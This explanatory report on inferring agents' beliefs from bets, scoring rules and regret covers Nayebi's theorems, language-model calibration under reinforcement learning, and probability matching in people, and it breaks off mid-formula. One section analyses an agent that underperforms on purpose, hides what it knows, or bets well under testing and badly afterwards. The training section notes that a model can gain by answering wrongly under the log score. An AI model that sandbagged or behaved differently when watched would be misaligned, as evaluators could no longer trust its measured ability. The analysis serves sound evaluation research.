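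For human participants, both research groups favour keeping the numbers off the choice screen. Healy would explain the payments only in the instructions. Danz and colleagues got fairly accurate reports from a short description without numbers, but are uneasy about relying on incentives that work best when people do not look at them closely. They suggest asking for less precision in return for simpler and stronger incentives. An observer who only needs to know whether a belief is above 0.3 can ask just that. An observer who only needs to know which outcome is more likely can ask the participant to name it and pay a prize if the named outcome occurs. With two possible outcomes, this is an even-odds bet.

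## Score one even-odds bet made by a stochastic policy

In an even-odds bet on the bag, suppose red has probability p and the agent picks the ticket on red with probability q. Its probability of success is

V = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1).

The formula assumes that the agent's choice does not affect the draw, and that any randomness the agent uses to choose is independent of the draw. Nayebi ensures the first assumption holds in the theorems about partly hidden environments. The agent signals L or R, the environment ignores the signal, and the same sequence of actions follows either choice.

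### Mixing the tickets never helps

As q rises, V changes at the constant rate 2p − 1. V is therefore highest at q = 1 if p is above one half, and at q = 0 if p is below it. When p is exactly one half, the policy wins half the time whatever q is.

This is why, when p = 0.7, always picking red wins 70% of the time, while picking it with probability 0.7 wins only 58%. Setting q equal to p lowers the win rate most when p = 0.75, from 75% to 62.5%.

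V is the expected linear score with q in place of the report, so q goes to 0 or 1 for the same reason reports do under that score. The observer therefore can't read q as the agent's belief. An agent that gives red a probability of 0.51 and wants to win picks red every time, so an observer who took q = 1 as its belief would be off by 0.49.

### Regret limits the probability of a wrong bet

If the agent does well, q is related to p, even though q is not a belief. Nayebi's Lemma 1 gives the exact relation in terms of the wrong-bet probability w, which Nayebi calls the "wrong-action mass". This probability is 1 − q if red is more likely and q if blue is more likely.

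Take any two actions, and suppose the better one succeeds with probability u₁ and the worse one with probability u₂. The agent picks the worse one with probability w, so

V = (1 − w)·u₁ + w·u₂ = u₁ − w(u₁ − u₂).

The best achievable success probability, V\*, is u₁, because V is linear and so has its maximum at one end. The normalised regret is therefore

δ = 1 − V/V\* = w(u₁ − u₂)/u₁.

In an even-odds bet with margin m, the better ticket wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. The difference is 2m, which gives

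δ = w · 2m/(½ + m) = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

For the agent that picks red with probability 0.7, m = 0.2 and w = 0.3, so δ = 0.3 × 0.8/1.4 = 0.171. The direct calculation, 1 − 0.58/0.70, gives the same figure. The agent's chance of success is about 17% lower than it could have been.

The factor 4m/(1 + 2m) is the regret of an agent that always picks the wrong ticket. Its derivative, 4/(1 + 2m)², is positive, so the factor grows with the margin. If the margin is at least some number γ, the factor is at least c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), and so

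w ≤ δ/c(γ).

In the example, γ = 0.2 gives c(γ) = 0.571 and a limit of 0.3, the actual value of w. An observer who knew only that the margin was at least 0.1 would get a weaker limit of 0.51. Nayebi describes the inequality as an instance of a standard way of decomposing regret, citing a 2006 paper by Bartlett and colleagues. The new part is using it to draw conclusions about agents.

The table shows how often an agent with a normalised regret of 0.02 can pick the wrong ticket.

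| Probability of the likelier colour | Regret of always picking the wrong ticket | Largest possible w if δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.039 | 0.51 |
| 0.55 | 0.182 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.571 | 0.035 |
| 0.90 | 0.889 | 0.023 |

If red has probability 0.505, an agent that always picks blue wins 49.5% of the time, while the best it could do is 50.5%. It loses slightly less than 2% of its achievable success, so a regret of 0.02 is compatible with any choice. Low regret can't constrain bets near one half because both choices win almost equally often.

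An observer who sees q and knows that the regret on the bet is low can bound p, but q itself may fall outside the bounds. Suppose the agent picks red with probability 0.7 and its regret is at most 0.05. If red is more likely, w is 0.3 and the formula gives a margin of at most 0.045. If blue is more likely, w is 0.7 and the margin is at most 0.019. So p must lie between about 0.48 and 0.55, and the observer would be wrong to take 0.7 as its value.

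An observer can also infer less from low regret when the agent randomises. A deterministic agent has w = 0 or w = 1, so at p = 0.7 its regret is either 0 or 0.571. If the observer knows that the regret is at most 0.2, the agent must have picked red. A stochastic agent with the same regret limit could pick blue up to 35% of the time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends an earlier theorem about deterministic agents to stochastic ones. It describes the same effect, in which a nearly optimal stochastic policy can avoid learning exactly which strategies are best by mixing them.

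### Averages over many bets

An evaluator will rarely know the regret on each bet, but may know the average. Nayebi's Theorem 2 covers this case. The agent's *history* is everything it has observed and done so far. A *test* consists of a sequence of actions to carry out next and a set of observation sequences that count as the event. The evaluator draws a history and a test at random, and the agent bets on whether the event will happen.

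Suppose the average normalised regret over these draws is at most δ̄, and a share s of the bets have a margin of at least γ. Call these the clear bets. On each of them, the regret is at least c(γ)·w. On the others it is at least zero. Averaging over all the bets gives

δ̄ ≥ s · c(γ) · (average w on the clear bets),

so the average w on the clear bets is at most δ̄/(s·c(γ)). That is the whole proof.

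Suppose the likelier side has probability 0.9 in 400 of 1,000 bets and 0.52 in the other 600. If the average regret is 0.03, the average wrong-bet probability on the first 400 is at most 0.03/(0.4 × 0.889), or 8.4%. Lowering γ to 0.02 includes all 1,000 bets but raises the limit to 39%. Both limits hold, so the evaluator can use whichever is more helpful.

An agent that never errs on the close bets and picks the wrong side of the clear ones 8.4% of the time has an average regret of exactly 0.03. An agent that tosses a coin for every close bet has the same average if it is wrong on only 1.9% of the clear bets, because the coin tosses contribute 0.023. The evaluator can't tell from the average which agent it has, so it has to allow for an error rate of 8.4% on the clear bets.

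The theorem does not limit w on any particular bet. An agent with an average regret of 0.03 could choose the wrong side with probability 1 in 33 of the 400 clear bets, if it made no other mistakes. If those 33 bets were all about the same subject, the agent might be thoroughly wrong about it and still pass.

Average regret also depends on the choice of tests. Suppose that L is the right answer in 98% of the tests and R in the other 2%, and that the right answer always has probability 0.9. An agent that signals L whatever it has observed then has an average regret of only 0.02 × 0.889 = 0.018. The Good Regulator Theorem, a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Nayebi connects the low regret of such an agent with a known weakness of the theorem, which is that a constant policy can sometimes regulate well without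 modelling anything.

To avoid this, Nayebi requires the evaluation to contain a positive share of clear bets in each direction. This condition is weak, because even a 2% share satisfies it. If at least a share s′ of the tests clearly favour R, an agent that always signals L has an average regret of at least s′·c(γ), so the evaluator has to measure a regret below that figure to rule out this policy. This is much easier with balanced tests, because a constant policy has an average regret of 0.44 if half the bets clearly favour each side at 0.9.

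### Even-odds bets reveal only a side

Even a perfect agent's choice reveals very little about p, because the agent picks red whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. Repeating the offer doesn't help, since the agent makes the same choice every time.

An imperfect agent with low regret is hardly more informative. Suppose an agent picks red with probability 0.97 and its regret is at most 0.05. If blue is more likely, the agent makes the worse bet with probability w = 0.97, so the margin is at most 0.013. If red is more likely, w is 0.03, and the regret is below 0.05 whatever the margin. The observer learns only that p, the probability of red, is between 0.487 and 1.

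Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows that offering bets on many different events sometimes teaches the observer nothing more, even if the agent answers every even-odds bet perfectly. The proof uses an environment with four hidden states and a screen that can show u, 0 or 1. The environment starts in state x₀ with probability p, which is above one half, and otherwise in state x₁. The screen shows u in both states, so the agent cannot tell which one it is in. Whatever the agent does, x₀ leads to y₀, where the screen shows 0 for ever, and x₁ leads to y₁, where it shows 1 for ever.

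In the bag example, somebody has drawn a ball and sealed it in a box. Opening the box reveals the ball's colour, which is the same every time. Every bet on future observations is therefore a bet on that one past draw. All events fall into one of four groups.

| The event includes | Its probability | If p = 0.51 | If p = 0.99 | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both all 0s and all 1s | 1 | 1 | 1 | L (it will happen) |
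| All 0s only | p | 0.51 | 0.99 | L |
| All 1s only | 1 − p | 0.49 | 0.01 | R (it will not) |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | R |

The best answers are the same for both values of p, and none is a tie. An observer who saw the agent's answers to every possible even-odds bet could not distinguish a 51% chance from a 99% chance.

Independent draws would let the observer learn more from even-odds bets. If the first ball is replaced, the probability of getting at least one red ball in two draws passes one half when p is about 0.29, so an even-odds bet on that event would separate a p of 0.2 from a p of 0.4. The sealed box allows no second draw, but the observer can instead add a lottery with a known chance of winning, which turns the even-odds bet into a threshold bet.

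*General Agents Contain World Models* describes a more extreme case, in which every state of the environment produces the same observation. The best policy for any goal stated in terms of observations then does not depend on how the environment moves between states, so nobody can recover those movements from the policy.

### Low regret in place of honesty

In the first version of the paper, posted in March 2026, Nayebi compared the betting goals with proper scoring rules and wrote that the argument does not assume truthful reporting of probabilities. The paper appeared at a conference in August. In a later version, Nayebi changed the comparison, writing that the betting goals use "precise success probabilities rather than truthful reports".

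The March wording is true, but it wrongly suggests that scoring-rule theory assumes truthful reports. Gneiting and Raftery assume only that the forecaster wants to maximise her reward, and honesty under a strictly proper score follows from that.

Nayebi instead assumes only that the agent's regret is low, and nothing about what the agent wants or believes. Regret compares the agent's success with the best that anyone could achieve given p, so the assumption doesn't involve the belief b. The conclusion also involves p and not b. The agent rarely picks the side that is less likely to win, except when the two sides are nearly equally likely to win.

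The theories differ in two ways. The agent bets instead of reporting, and the observer relies on the agent's performance instead of its motives. Either change is possible without the other.

| | The agent maximises its expected reward by its own belief | The agent's regret, measured against p, is low |
|---|---|---|
| Report under the quadratic score | The report equals b | The report is close to p |
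| Even-odds bet | The agent picks the side that b favours | The agent rarely picks the wrong side of a clear bet |

Scoring-rule theory belongs in the top left of the table and Nayebi's theorem in the bottom right. The top right follows from how much a false report lowers the expected score. If an agent's average quadratic score is within 0.01 of the best possible, its report is within 0.1 of p. This holds even if the agent is dishonest or has no belief, because the condition depends only on how close the report is to p.

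Nayebi therefore avoids assumptions about motive by measuring regret against p, not by using bets. The same approach would work for reports and would reveal more, because a report with a small shortfall locates p to within a tenth, while a bet with no regret shows only which side of 1/2 p is on. The case for bets has to rest on other grounds, such as that many agents act without ever stating a probability.

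Scoring-rule theory tolerates small failures of maximisation in much the same way as Nayebi's betting theorem tolerates small regrets, so allowing for imperfect agents is not the difference between them. If an agent's expected quadratic score, calculated from its own belief b, is within 0.01 of the maximum, the agent reports a number within 0.1 of b.

### Who measures the regret?

An evaluator can count how often an agent wins, but the win rate alone does not determine the agent's regret. Suppose an agent wins 70% of its bets. If the likelier side had probability 0.7 every time, the agent made no mistakes and its regret is 0. If every event was either certain to happen or certain not to, the agent chose wrongly in 30% of the bets and its regret is 0.3. To calculate the regret, the evaluator also needs V\*, which depends on p.

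V\* is at most 1, so the regret is at most 1 − V. An agent that wins 97% of its bets therefore has an average regret of at most 0.03. This shortcut helps only if most of the events are nearly certain, unlike the bets on the bag, where no agent could win 97% of the time.

An evaluator who built the environment can calculate p exactly, and one who can repeat the same draw many times can estimate it. These evaluators don't need the agent's bets to find p, but they can use them to study the agent, for example to test whether it can tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. An evaluator who wants to learn an unknown probability has to test the agent on events with known probabilities and then assume that its regret stays low on the others. This is still an assumption about the agent, but a different one from assuming that it wants to maximise a score.

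### Agents that are misinformed, uncooperative or busy with something else

The two kinds of assumption fail for different agents. The table shows five agents facing the bag in which seven of the ten balls are red. The last agent values any reward three times as much if the ball is blue, perhaps because it has a debt that comes due only in that case.

| Agent | b | Ticket | δ | Report under the quadratic score |
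|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, wants to win | 0.7 | Red | 0 | 0.7 |
| Slightly misinformed, wants to win | 0.6 | Red | 0 | 0.6 |
| Badly misinformed, wants to win | 0.4 | Blue | 0.571 | 0.4 |
| Well informed, wants to do badly | 0.7 | Blue | 0.571 | 0 |
| Well informed, needs rewards more if blue | 0.7 | Blue | 0.571 | 0.44 |

The slightly misinformed agent has no regret. Its belief is wrong but on the right side of one half, so it still chooses the better side of the bet. Low regret therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate belief. In this case the observer learns more from a proper score, because the agent reports 0.6 and the observer can see the mistake.

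The badly misinformed agent wants a high score, exactly as scoring-rule theory assumes, and it honestly reports 0.4. This report matches its belief exactly, even though it is a poor guide to the bag. The betting theorem doesn't help here because the regret is high. With δ = 0.571 and γ = 0.2, the limit on w is 1, which any agent satisfies.

An agent that underperforms on purpose makes the same choices as the badly misinformed one, so an evaluator who sees only the tickets can't tell whether the agent miscounted the balls or is hiding what it knows. Nayebi's theorem shows that low regret implies good bets, but it doesn't follow that an agent that bets badly is ignorant.

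However, a saboteur that picks the wrong side of every clear bet can be detected, because it wins much less often than a coin toss would. To pick the wrong side reliably, it has to identify the right one, so the evaluator could find the right side by reversing its answers. A more careful saboteur tosses a coin for each bet. At p = 0.7 its regret is 0.286, the same as that of an agent that has no information and guesses.

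The proper score also fails with an agent that wants to do badly, and here it is more misleading than the betting theorem. An observer who assumes that the agent is maximising its score will take the report of 0 for a sincere belief. An evaluator using the betting theorem must first establish low regret and won't be able to, so the theorem never yields a false conclusion about this agent. This advantage depends on the evaluator being able to measure the regret, and it applies only to the bets measured. An agent could bet well while being tested and badly afterwards, or place its few permitted mistakes where they do the most harm, as in the example of the 33 bets.

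The agent that needs rewards more if the ball is blue picks blue because that ticket is worth more to it, not because it is trying to fail. The ticket on red is worth 0.7 to it and the ticket on blue is worth 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. It would switch to red only if its belief in red rose above 0.75. If the evaluator's events rarely have probabilities between 0.5 and 0.75, this agent will have low regret on average and will look as if it only wanted to win. The theorem still holds, because the agent usually picks the likelier side. But an observer who took a choice of blue to mean a belief in red below one half would be wrong about every event in that range.

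An agent can also have low regret without having its own opinion about the event. A program that copies the choices of a well-informed adviser has as little regret as the adviser, but any belief about the bag is the adviser's.

An observer who wants to infer anything about b from a bet must therefore assume that the agent picks the side it believes in. This is the same sort of assumption about motive that scoring-rule theory makes, and it has the same weaknesses. Nayebi's theorem doesn't need this assumption because its conclusion is not about belief.

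### What an agent with low regret must remember

The theorem is still informative about the inside of an agent, but in a narrower sense. Suppose there are two bags of balls, one 70% red and the other 30% red. The agent sees inside one bag, which is then closed and looks just like the other. Later, somebody offers the agent an even-odds bet on a draw from that bag.

If the agent has kept no trace of what it saw, it must choose red with the same probability q in both cases. It then bets wrongly with probability 1 − q on the mostly red bag and q on the mostly blue one. If the bags are equally likely, these probabilities average ½ for any q, so the average regret is ½ × 0.571 = 0.286. An agent with lower average regret must have retained something that distinguishes the bags. Nayebi's Theorem 5 generalises the argument to any pair of histories that end with the same observation but require opposite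 bets.

The agent need only retain a single mark meaning "red" or "blue", not a probability or a count of the balls of each colour. Nayebi defines a predictive world model as an internal mechanism that can determine or approximate the probabilities of the tested events, but even-odds bets alone require much less. So after proving Theorem 2, Nayebi claims only a "minimal, decision-relevant" version of such a model, which is enough to choose sides.

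In an informal account of the paper, Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. If 70% of the balls in one bag were red and 90% in the other, red would be the right ticket for both, so an agent could forget which bag it had seen and still win as often as possible.

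## Find out what produced the choice probabilities

An observer offers an agent a choice between a ticket on red and a ticket on blue a hundred times, and the agent takes red seventy times, so q = 0.7. Several unrelated processes can produce this frequency, and q depends on the contents of the bag in only some of them. So q may not be the agent's belief, even though it matches the proportion of red balls in the bag, seven out of ten.

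### Scoring the whole distribution

Language models are programs that generate text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their training starts with next-word prediction. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows in the training text. Suppose the text is a record of draws from the bag and the model gives "red" probability q. Its expected score is

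p·ln q + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q).

This is the logarithmic score with q in place of the report, so the best q is p. q serves as a reported probability, even though nobody asked for one, because the score depends on the whole distribution rather than on which token the model would have picked. A model that has learned the record perfectly and generates text by sampling will write "red" seven times in ten.

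In this formula p is the frequency of "red" in the text, which can differ from the frequency of red in the bag. For this reason, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that researchers should not read token probabilities as probabilities of events. They cite evidence that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. p also depends on the kind of text. If the text consists of guesses by people who looked into the bag and wanted to be right, nearly all the guesses are "red", and a perfect next-word predictor has a q close to 1.

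For factual questions, the probabilities are better than this argument might suggest. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. In more than 650 experiments with trivia and mathematics questions, models trained only to predict the next word were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones.

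Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the logarithmic score. If a model gave its top answer a 70% probability on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, it could improve its score by moving some probability to other answers, and training should make such an easy improvement. The model can make this adjustment only if it can predict its confidence before it starts to answer. When the same models reasoned step by step about mathematics, where they can't predict the answer in advance, they were poorly calibrated.

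The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Most texts that answer a trivia question record a fact, which is the favourable case in Wagner and Abend's scheme, while guesses about an undrawn ball are the unfavourable case.

### Rewarding only the ticket picked

Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples an answer and gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The reward for a sampled answer doesn't depend on q, the probability the model gave that answer. The expected reward is linear in q, so the best q is 0 or 1.

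Training takes time to reach the optimum. Neural networks usually adjust the log-odds θ = ln(q/(1 − q)) rather than q itself, and the slope of the success probability with respect to θ is (2p − 1)·q(1 − q). If p is above one half, this slope is positive at every q between 0 and 1, so training keeps raising q. A policy that starts at 0.5 passes 0.7 on its way to 1 whether p is 0.55 or 0.95, so under this kind of training, q = 0.7 may show only that training ended early.

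*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states the result for whole responses: without a term that rewards randomness, any optimal policy puts all its probability on one correct response. This is slightly too strong, because a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much. The result holds when one response is strictly better than the rest, as with the tickets.

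Ma and colleagues measured the drift towards certainty in the model Qwen3-8B. During reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five mathematics tests, its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The usual measure of calibration, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For the model's token probabilities, this error fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but Ma and colleagues warn that it can fall simply because a model answers more questions correctly.

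A comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues suggests that the type of score used in training affects calibration more than the extra training does. The original model and a version of it fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with the logarithmic score, and both were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further to favour the answers people preferred was much worse calibrated.

Wagner and Abend object to calling this a failure of calibration. A model rewarded for being right should always give its best guess, however unsure it is, so its token probabilities were never supposed to match its chance of being right. They call comparing the two a "category error". They are right about what the reward encourages, but users who take token probabilities for confidence will still be misled.

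### Reward plus an entropy bonus

Many training methods pay the policy a little for staying random. The usual measure of randomness is *entropy*, H(q) = −q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q), which is zero when q is 0 or 1 and highest at one half. With a bonus of weight τ, the policy maximises

(1 − p) + q(2p − 1) + τ·H(q).

The derivative with respect to q is (2p − 1) − τ·ln(q/(1 − q)). Setting it to zero gives odds of q/(1 − q) = exp((2p − 1)/τ), and therefore

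q = 1/(1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/τ)).

The second derivative, −τ/(q(1 − q)), is always negative, so this is the only maximum. For p = 0.7, the formula gives q = 0.69 at τ = 0.5 and q = 0.98 at τ = 0.1. The first policy's q is close to p only because of the value of τ, but an observer who saw only that policy might conclude that it samples according to the true probability.

No single τ makes q equal to p everywhere, but the two can be close by accident over a fairly wide range. At τ = 0.5, the policy picks red with probability 0.60 when p is 0.6 and 0.77 when p is 0.8. The difference is clear only when p is near 0 or 1. If every ball is red, for example, the policy still picks blue 12% of the time.

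An observer who knows τ can invert the formula:

p = ½ + (τ/2)·ln(q/(1 − q)).

A q of 0.7 then implies a p of 0.71 if τ is 0.5, but only 0.54 if τ is 0.1. You can learn more about p from this kind of policy than from one that always picks the better ticket, because its choices are more random when the tickets are closer in value.

The formula is a two-option case of the *softmax* or quantal response, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(expected utility / temperature). Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) point out in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* that this response approaches the best action as the temperature falls to zero and a uniform choice as the temperature grows. They also give a reason to randomise that doesn't apply to the bag. An opponent who chooses the outcomes can exploit an agent that always takes the action its predictions favour,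 while softmax responses to suitable predictions do nearly as well over time as the best fixed action.

The softmax response is not quite the same as sampling from a language model at the same temperature, although Mohri and colleagues equate the two. Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds of the model's own distribution by T, so a model that gives "red" probability 0.7 writes it with probability 0.7 at T = 1. The softmax response uses the probabilities of winning instead of their logarithms, so at T = 1 it picks red with probability 0.60.

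### People who match frequencies

Since the 1950s, psychologists have seen people behave like the third agent in the report's opening table, which chooses red about as often as red wins. They call this *probability matching*. In the standard experiment, a participant repeatedly guesses which of two events will happen and learns after each guess whether it was right.

In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) paid people for picking the right shape on a screen in 240 trials. The best shape was right 70% of the time. In one version a single other shape was right the remaining 30%, and in another version two other shapes were right 15% of the time each. Across the two versions, participants picked the best shape about 70% of the time in the first 60 trials, and significantly more often from the middle of the experiment onwards.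 They came closer to always picking it when there were three shapes. Guinea baboons, which earned wheat pellets in the same task, tended to settle on the best shape in both versions.

One explanation is that people expect about seven reds in ten draws, so they guess red about seven times. When researchers described several strategies to undergraduates and asked which they would use, most chose matching. The experiments in *Banking on a Bad Bet* support this explanation, because matching became less common under conditions that weakened people's expectations about the whole sequence.

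Another explanation is that people look for patterns in a sequence that has none. Participants who match most closely tend to do better when there is a pattern, and people match less when the sequence looks more random to them. Searching for patterns would also explain the result with three shapes, where patterns are harder to look for. It does not explain why people still match when they see only the totals and make all their predictions at once.

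Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, tried to measure each cause's contribution by fitting a learning model to the choices of 84 young adults. In their task, the more common outcome had probability 0.7. They estimated that 85% of participants searched for patterns, but that this reduced performance by only 6%. Trying out the other option reduced it by 19%, and giving too much weight to recent outcomes reduced it by 13%. These estimates depend on the learning model, but they suggest that pattern search can be common without being the main reason people lose.

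Participants who give weight to recent outcomes can produce matching without any idea of the probability. Suppose a participant stays with a colour after a win and switches after a loss. With two colours, they always pick the colour that came up last, so they pick red exactly as often as red is drawn. Their q is 0.7, although they remember only the last draw. Someone who goes by the majority of the last three draws picks red with probability 0.784.

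Researchers disagree about how common matching is. Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, found conflicting views on what the term means and whether the data are valid. The notes to Vecon Lab's classroom *Probability Matching Experiment* mention researchers who rarely see matching when money is at stake. But some people still randomise when money is at stake. When Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave people twenty copies of the same choice at once, a sizable fraction mixed their answers in every kind of task, even when one option was plainly better. For these people, q may reflect a general habit of mixing more than an opinion about the bag.

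### Let the model pick an answer and state a probability

If a model earns rewards only for correct answers, its choices stop carrying information about its uncertainty. Developers can ask for that information separately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and then state the probability r that the answer is correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of r. If the chosen answer is correct with probability s, the expected reward is

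s − s(1 − s) − (r − s)² = s² − (r − s)².

The best report is r = s, which gives an expected score of s², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. When it predicts the draw from the bag, it scores 0.49 on average by answering "red" and stating 0.7, and 0.09 by answering "blue" and stating 0.3. The best policy is therefore to always answer "red" (q = 1) and report its probability of being correct (r = 0.7).

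The logarithmic score does not work here, although it is strictly proper. An answer with s = 0.5 and an honest report has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 earns 0. Like the student who fails a test on purpose to make the result predictable, the model gains by answering wrongly whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness shrinks this range but never removes it. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded proper score avoids the problem if correctness has enough weight.

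They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. Training with the combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for training on correctness alone, and reduced the calibration error of the stated probabilities from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Using token probabilities as the confidence of the model trained only for correctness gave an error of 0.36, because that model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning.

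A calibration error of 0.03 doesn't show that the model could distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. A model that gave 62% for every question would have a calibration error close to zero and an average squared error of 0.235. The trained model's squared error was 0.21, so it had learned to make the distinction, but only moderately well.

Ma and colleagues later measured 56.5% accuracy on their mathematics tests with the combined reward, against 60.4% with ordinary training, a loss that the theorem does not predict. They prove that, for an overconfident model whose confidence tends to be higher when it is right, the adjustments that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues, whose theorem describes the best policy and not how training reaches it.

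Ma and colleagues therefore apply the two rewards to different tokens. The reasoning and the answer earn the reward for correctness, and only the stated probability earns the reward for calibration. Accuracy was 60.8%. The calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for the combined reward. Their theorem assumes a strictly proper score, but their calibration reward uses the absolute distance between the stated probability and a target. If the target is the correctness of a single answer, this is the improper linear score again. They partly correct this by mixing into the target the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question. Suppose the two parts have equal weight, the share is 0.7, and the model cannot tell its correct attempts from its incorrect ones. It then maximizes its expected calibration reward by stating 0.85.

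*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) asks the model for a second probability: that its reasoning is sound. It adds penalties if this probability is high for a wrong answer or differs from the first probability for a correct one. The table gives the paper's results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
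|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 41.2% | 0.54 | 43.5% | 0.49 |
| Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Correctness plus quadratic score | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |

The extra penalties make the reward improper, and a model that optimised it fully would understate its chances of being correct. If both penalties have weight 1 and an answer is correct with probability 0.7, the expected reward is highest when the first number is about 0.58. The method probably helps because trained models remain overconfident and the penalties push them towards caution.

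Even a strictly proper score can fail if the training algorithm alters it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a random event and rewarded them with the logarithmic score. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, samples several responses to each question and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO drove every reported probability to 0.01 or 0.99, with a calibration error of 0.24. Without the division, the error was 0.002. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

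The fault resembles that of skill scores, because the divisor depends on the outcome. If reports cluster tightly around r, the logarithmic rewards vary r/(1 − r) times as much when the ball is blue as when it is red. At r = 0.7 this ratio is 2.3, so the division shrinks the penalties for blue relative to those for red and moves the best report to 0.84. When reports cluster around 0.84, the ratio is 5.4 and the best report is 0.93. Repeating this moves the best report towards 1.

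*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training a model so that its choice probabilities over answers, grouped by meaning, are calibrated, without asking it to state a confidence. This would restore the link between q and the chance that the answer is right. But a user who then samples a single answer gets the lower success rate of an agent that mixes its tickets. To avoid that, the user has to sample several answers and take the most common one.

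### Change the stakes and the temperature

An observer can find out what a q of 0.7 means by keeping the bag the same and changing something else, such as the prize. If q expresses an estimate of p, doubling the prize gives no reason for q to change. If q comes from an entropy bonus, doubling the prize has the same effect as halving τ, so q rises. The table compares processes that all start at q = 0.7, with τ = 0.472 for the entropy bonus.

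| What produced q = 0.7 | q if the reward doubles | q if 99 balls in 100 are red |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score of the distribution | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Reward for winning, training stopped early | Higher | Higher |
| Reward for winning plus entropy bonus | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Picking the colour that came up last | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The developer can detect early stopping by training for longer, because q then continues towards 1. The logarithmic score and repeating the last colour drawn give the same frequencies in both columns, but the order of the choices distinguishes them. Someone who repeats the last colour always picks red after a red draw and blue after a blue one, while independently sampled choices don't depend on the previous draw.

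An experimenter can offer people more money. Feher da Silva and colleagues cite evidence that larger rewards and longer training both improve predictions in these tasks. Longer training also gives people more evidence about p, so only the effect of the money is a clear sign that q was not a fixed expression of belief. Announcing a larger prize to a trained model has no effect unless its policy depends on the prize, so the developer may have to retrain it with larger rewards.

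Changing the sampling temperature is easier but less informative. A language model that gives "red" probability 0.7 at T = 1 writes it with probability 0.84 at T = 0.5 and 0.60 at T = 2, whatever training produced the 0.7. The test shows that an observer needs to know the temperature before reading a frequency as a belief. It can't show whether the logarithmic score or the entropy bonus produced the policy, because both policies have the same log-odds and temperature only divides those.

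If q responds to the stakes as the entropy formula predicts, the observer can use a bag with known contents to estimate τ as (2p − 1)/ln(q/(1 − q)), then use that estimate to interpret the policy's choices on other bags. The observer can check whether the formula fits with a second known bag, preferably one with nearly all its balls the same colour.

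## Recover a probability from bets at many thresholds

An agent that wants to win answers an even-odds bet the same way whether the event has a 51% or a 99% chance. A threshold bet at 0.75 separates the two cases, because the agent takes the lottery if the chance is 51% and the ticket on the event if it is 99%. Nayebi builds a general method on this in Theorem 3. The method allows the agent to randomise, and doesn't require it to switch from the ticket to the lottery at a single threshold.

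### The procedure

The observer chooses a number of thresholds, K, and then takes four steps.

1. Fix the thresholds λ_k = (k − ½)/K, for k from 1 to K. With K = 10 they are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.
2. Offer the agent the threshold bet at each λ_k, with a lottery that is independent of the event.
3. Record q_k, the probability with which the agent takes the ticket at that threshold.
4. Average the results: p̂ = (q₁ + … + q_K)/K.

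If red has probability 0.7, a perfect agent takes the ticket at the seven thresholds from 0.05 to 0.65 and the lottery at the other three, so p̂ = 0.70. For such an agent, the average is the share of thresholds at which the ticket is better. Because the thresholds are at half-steps (0.05, 0.15 and so on), this share equals p rounded to the nearest tenth. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the share would be p rounded down to a tenth, which is 0.05 too low on average if probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

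Let δ be the average normalised regret over the K bets and over whatever events the evaluator draws. The theorem states that the mean squared error of p̂ is at most

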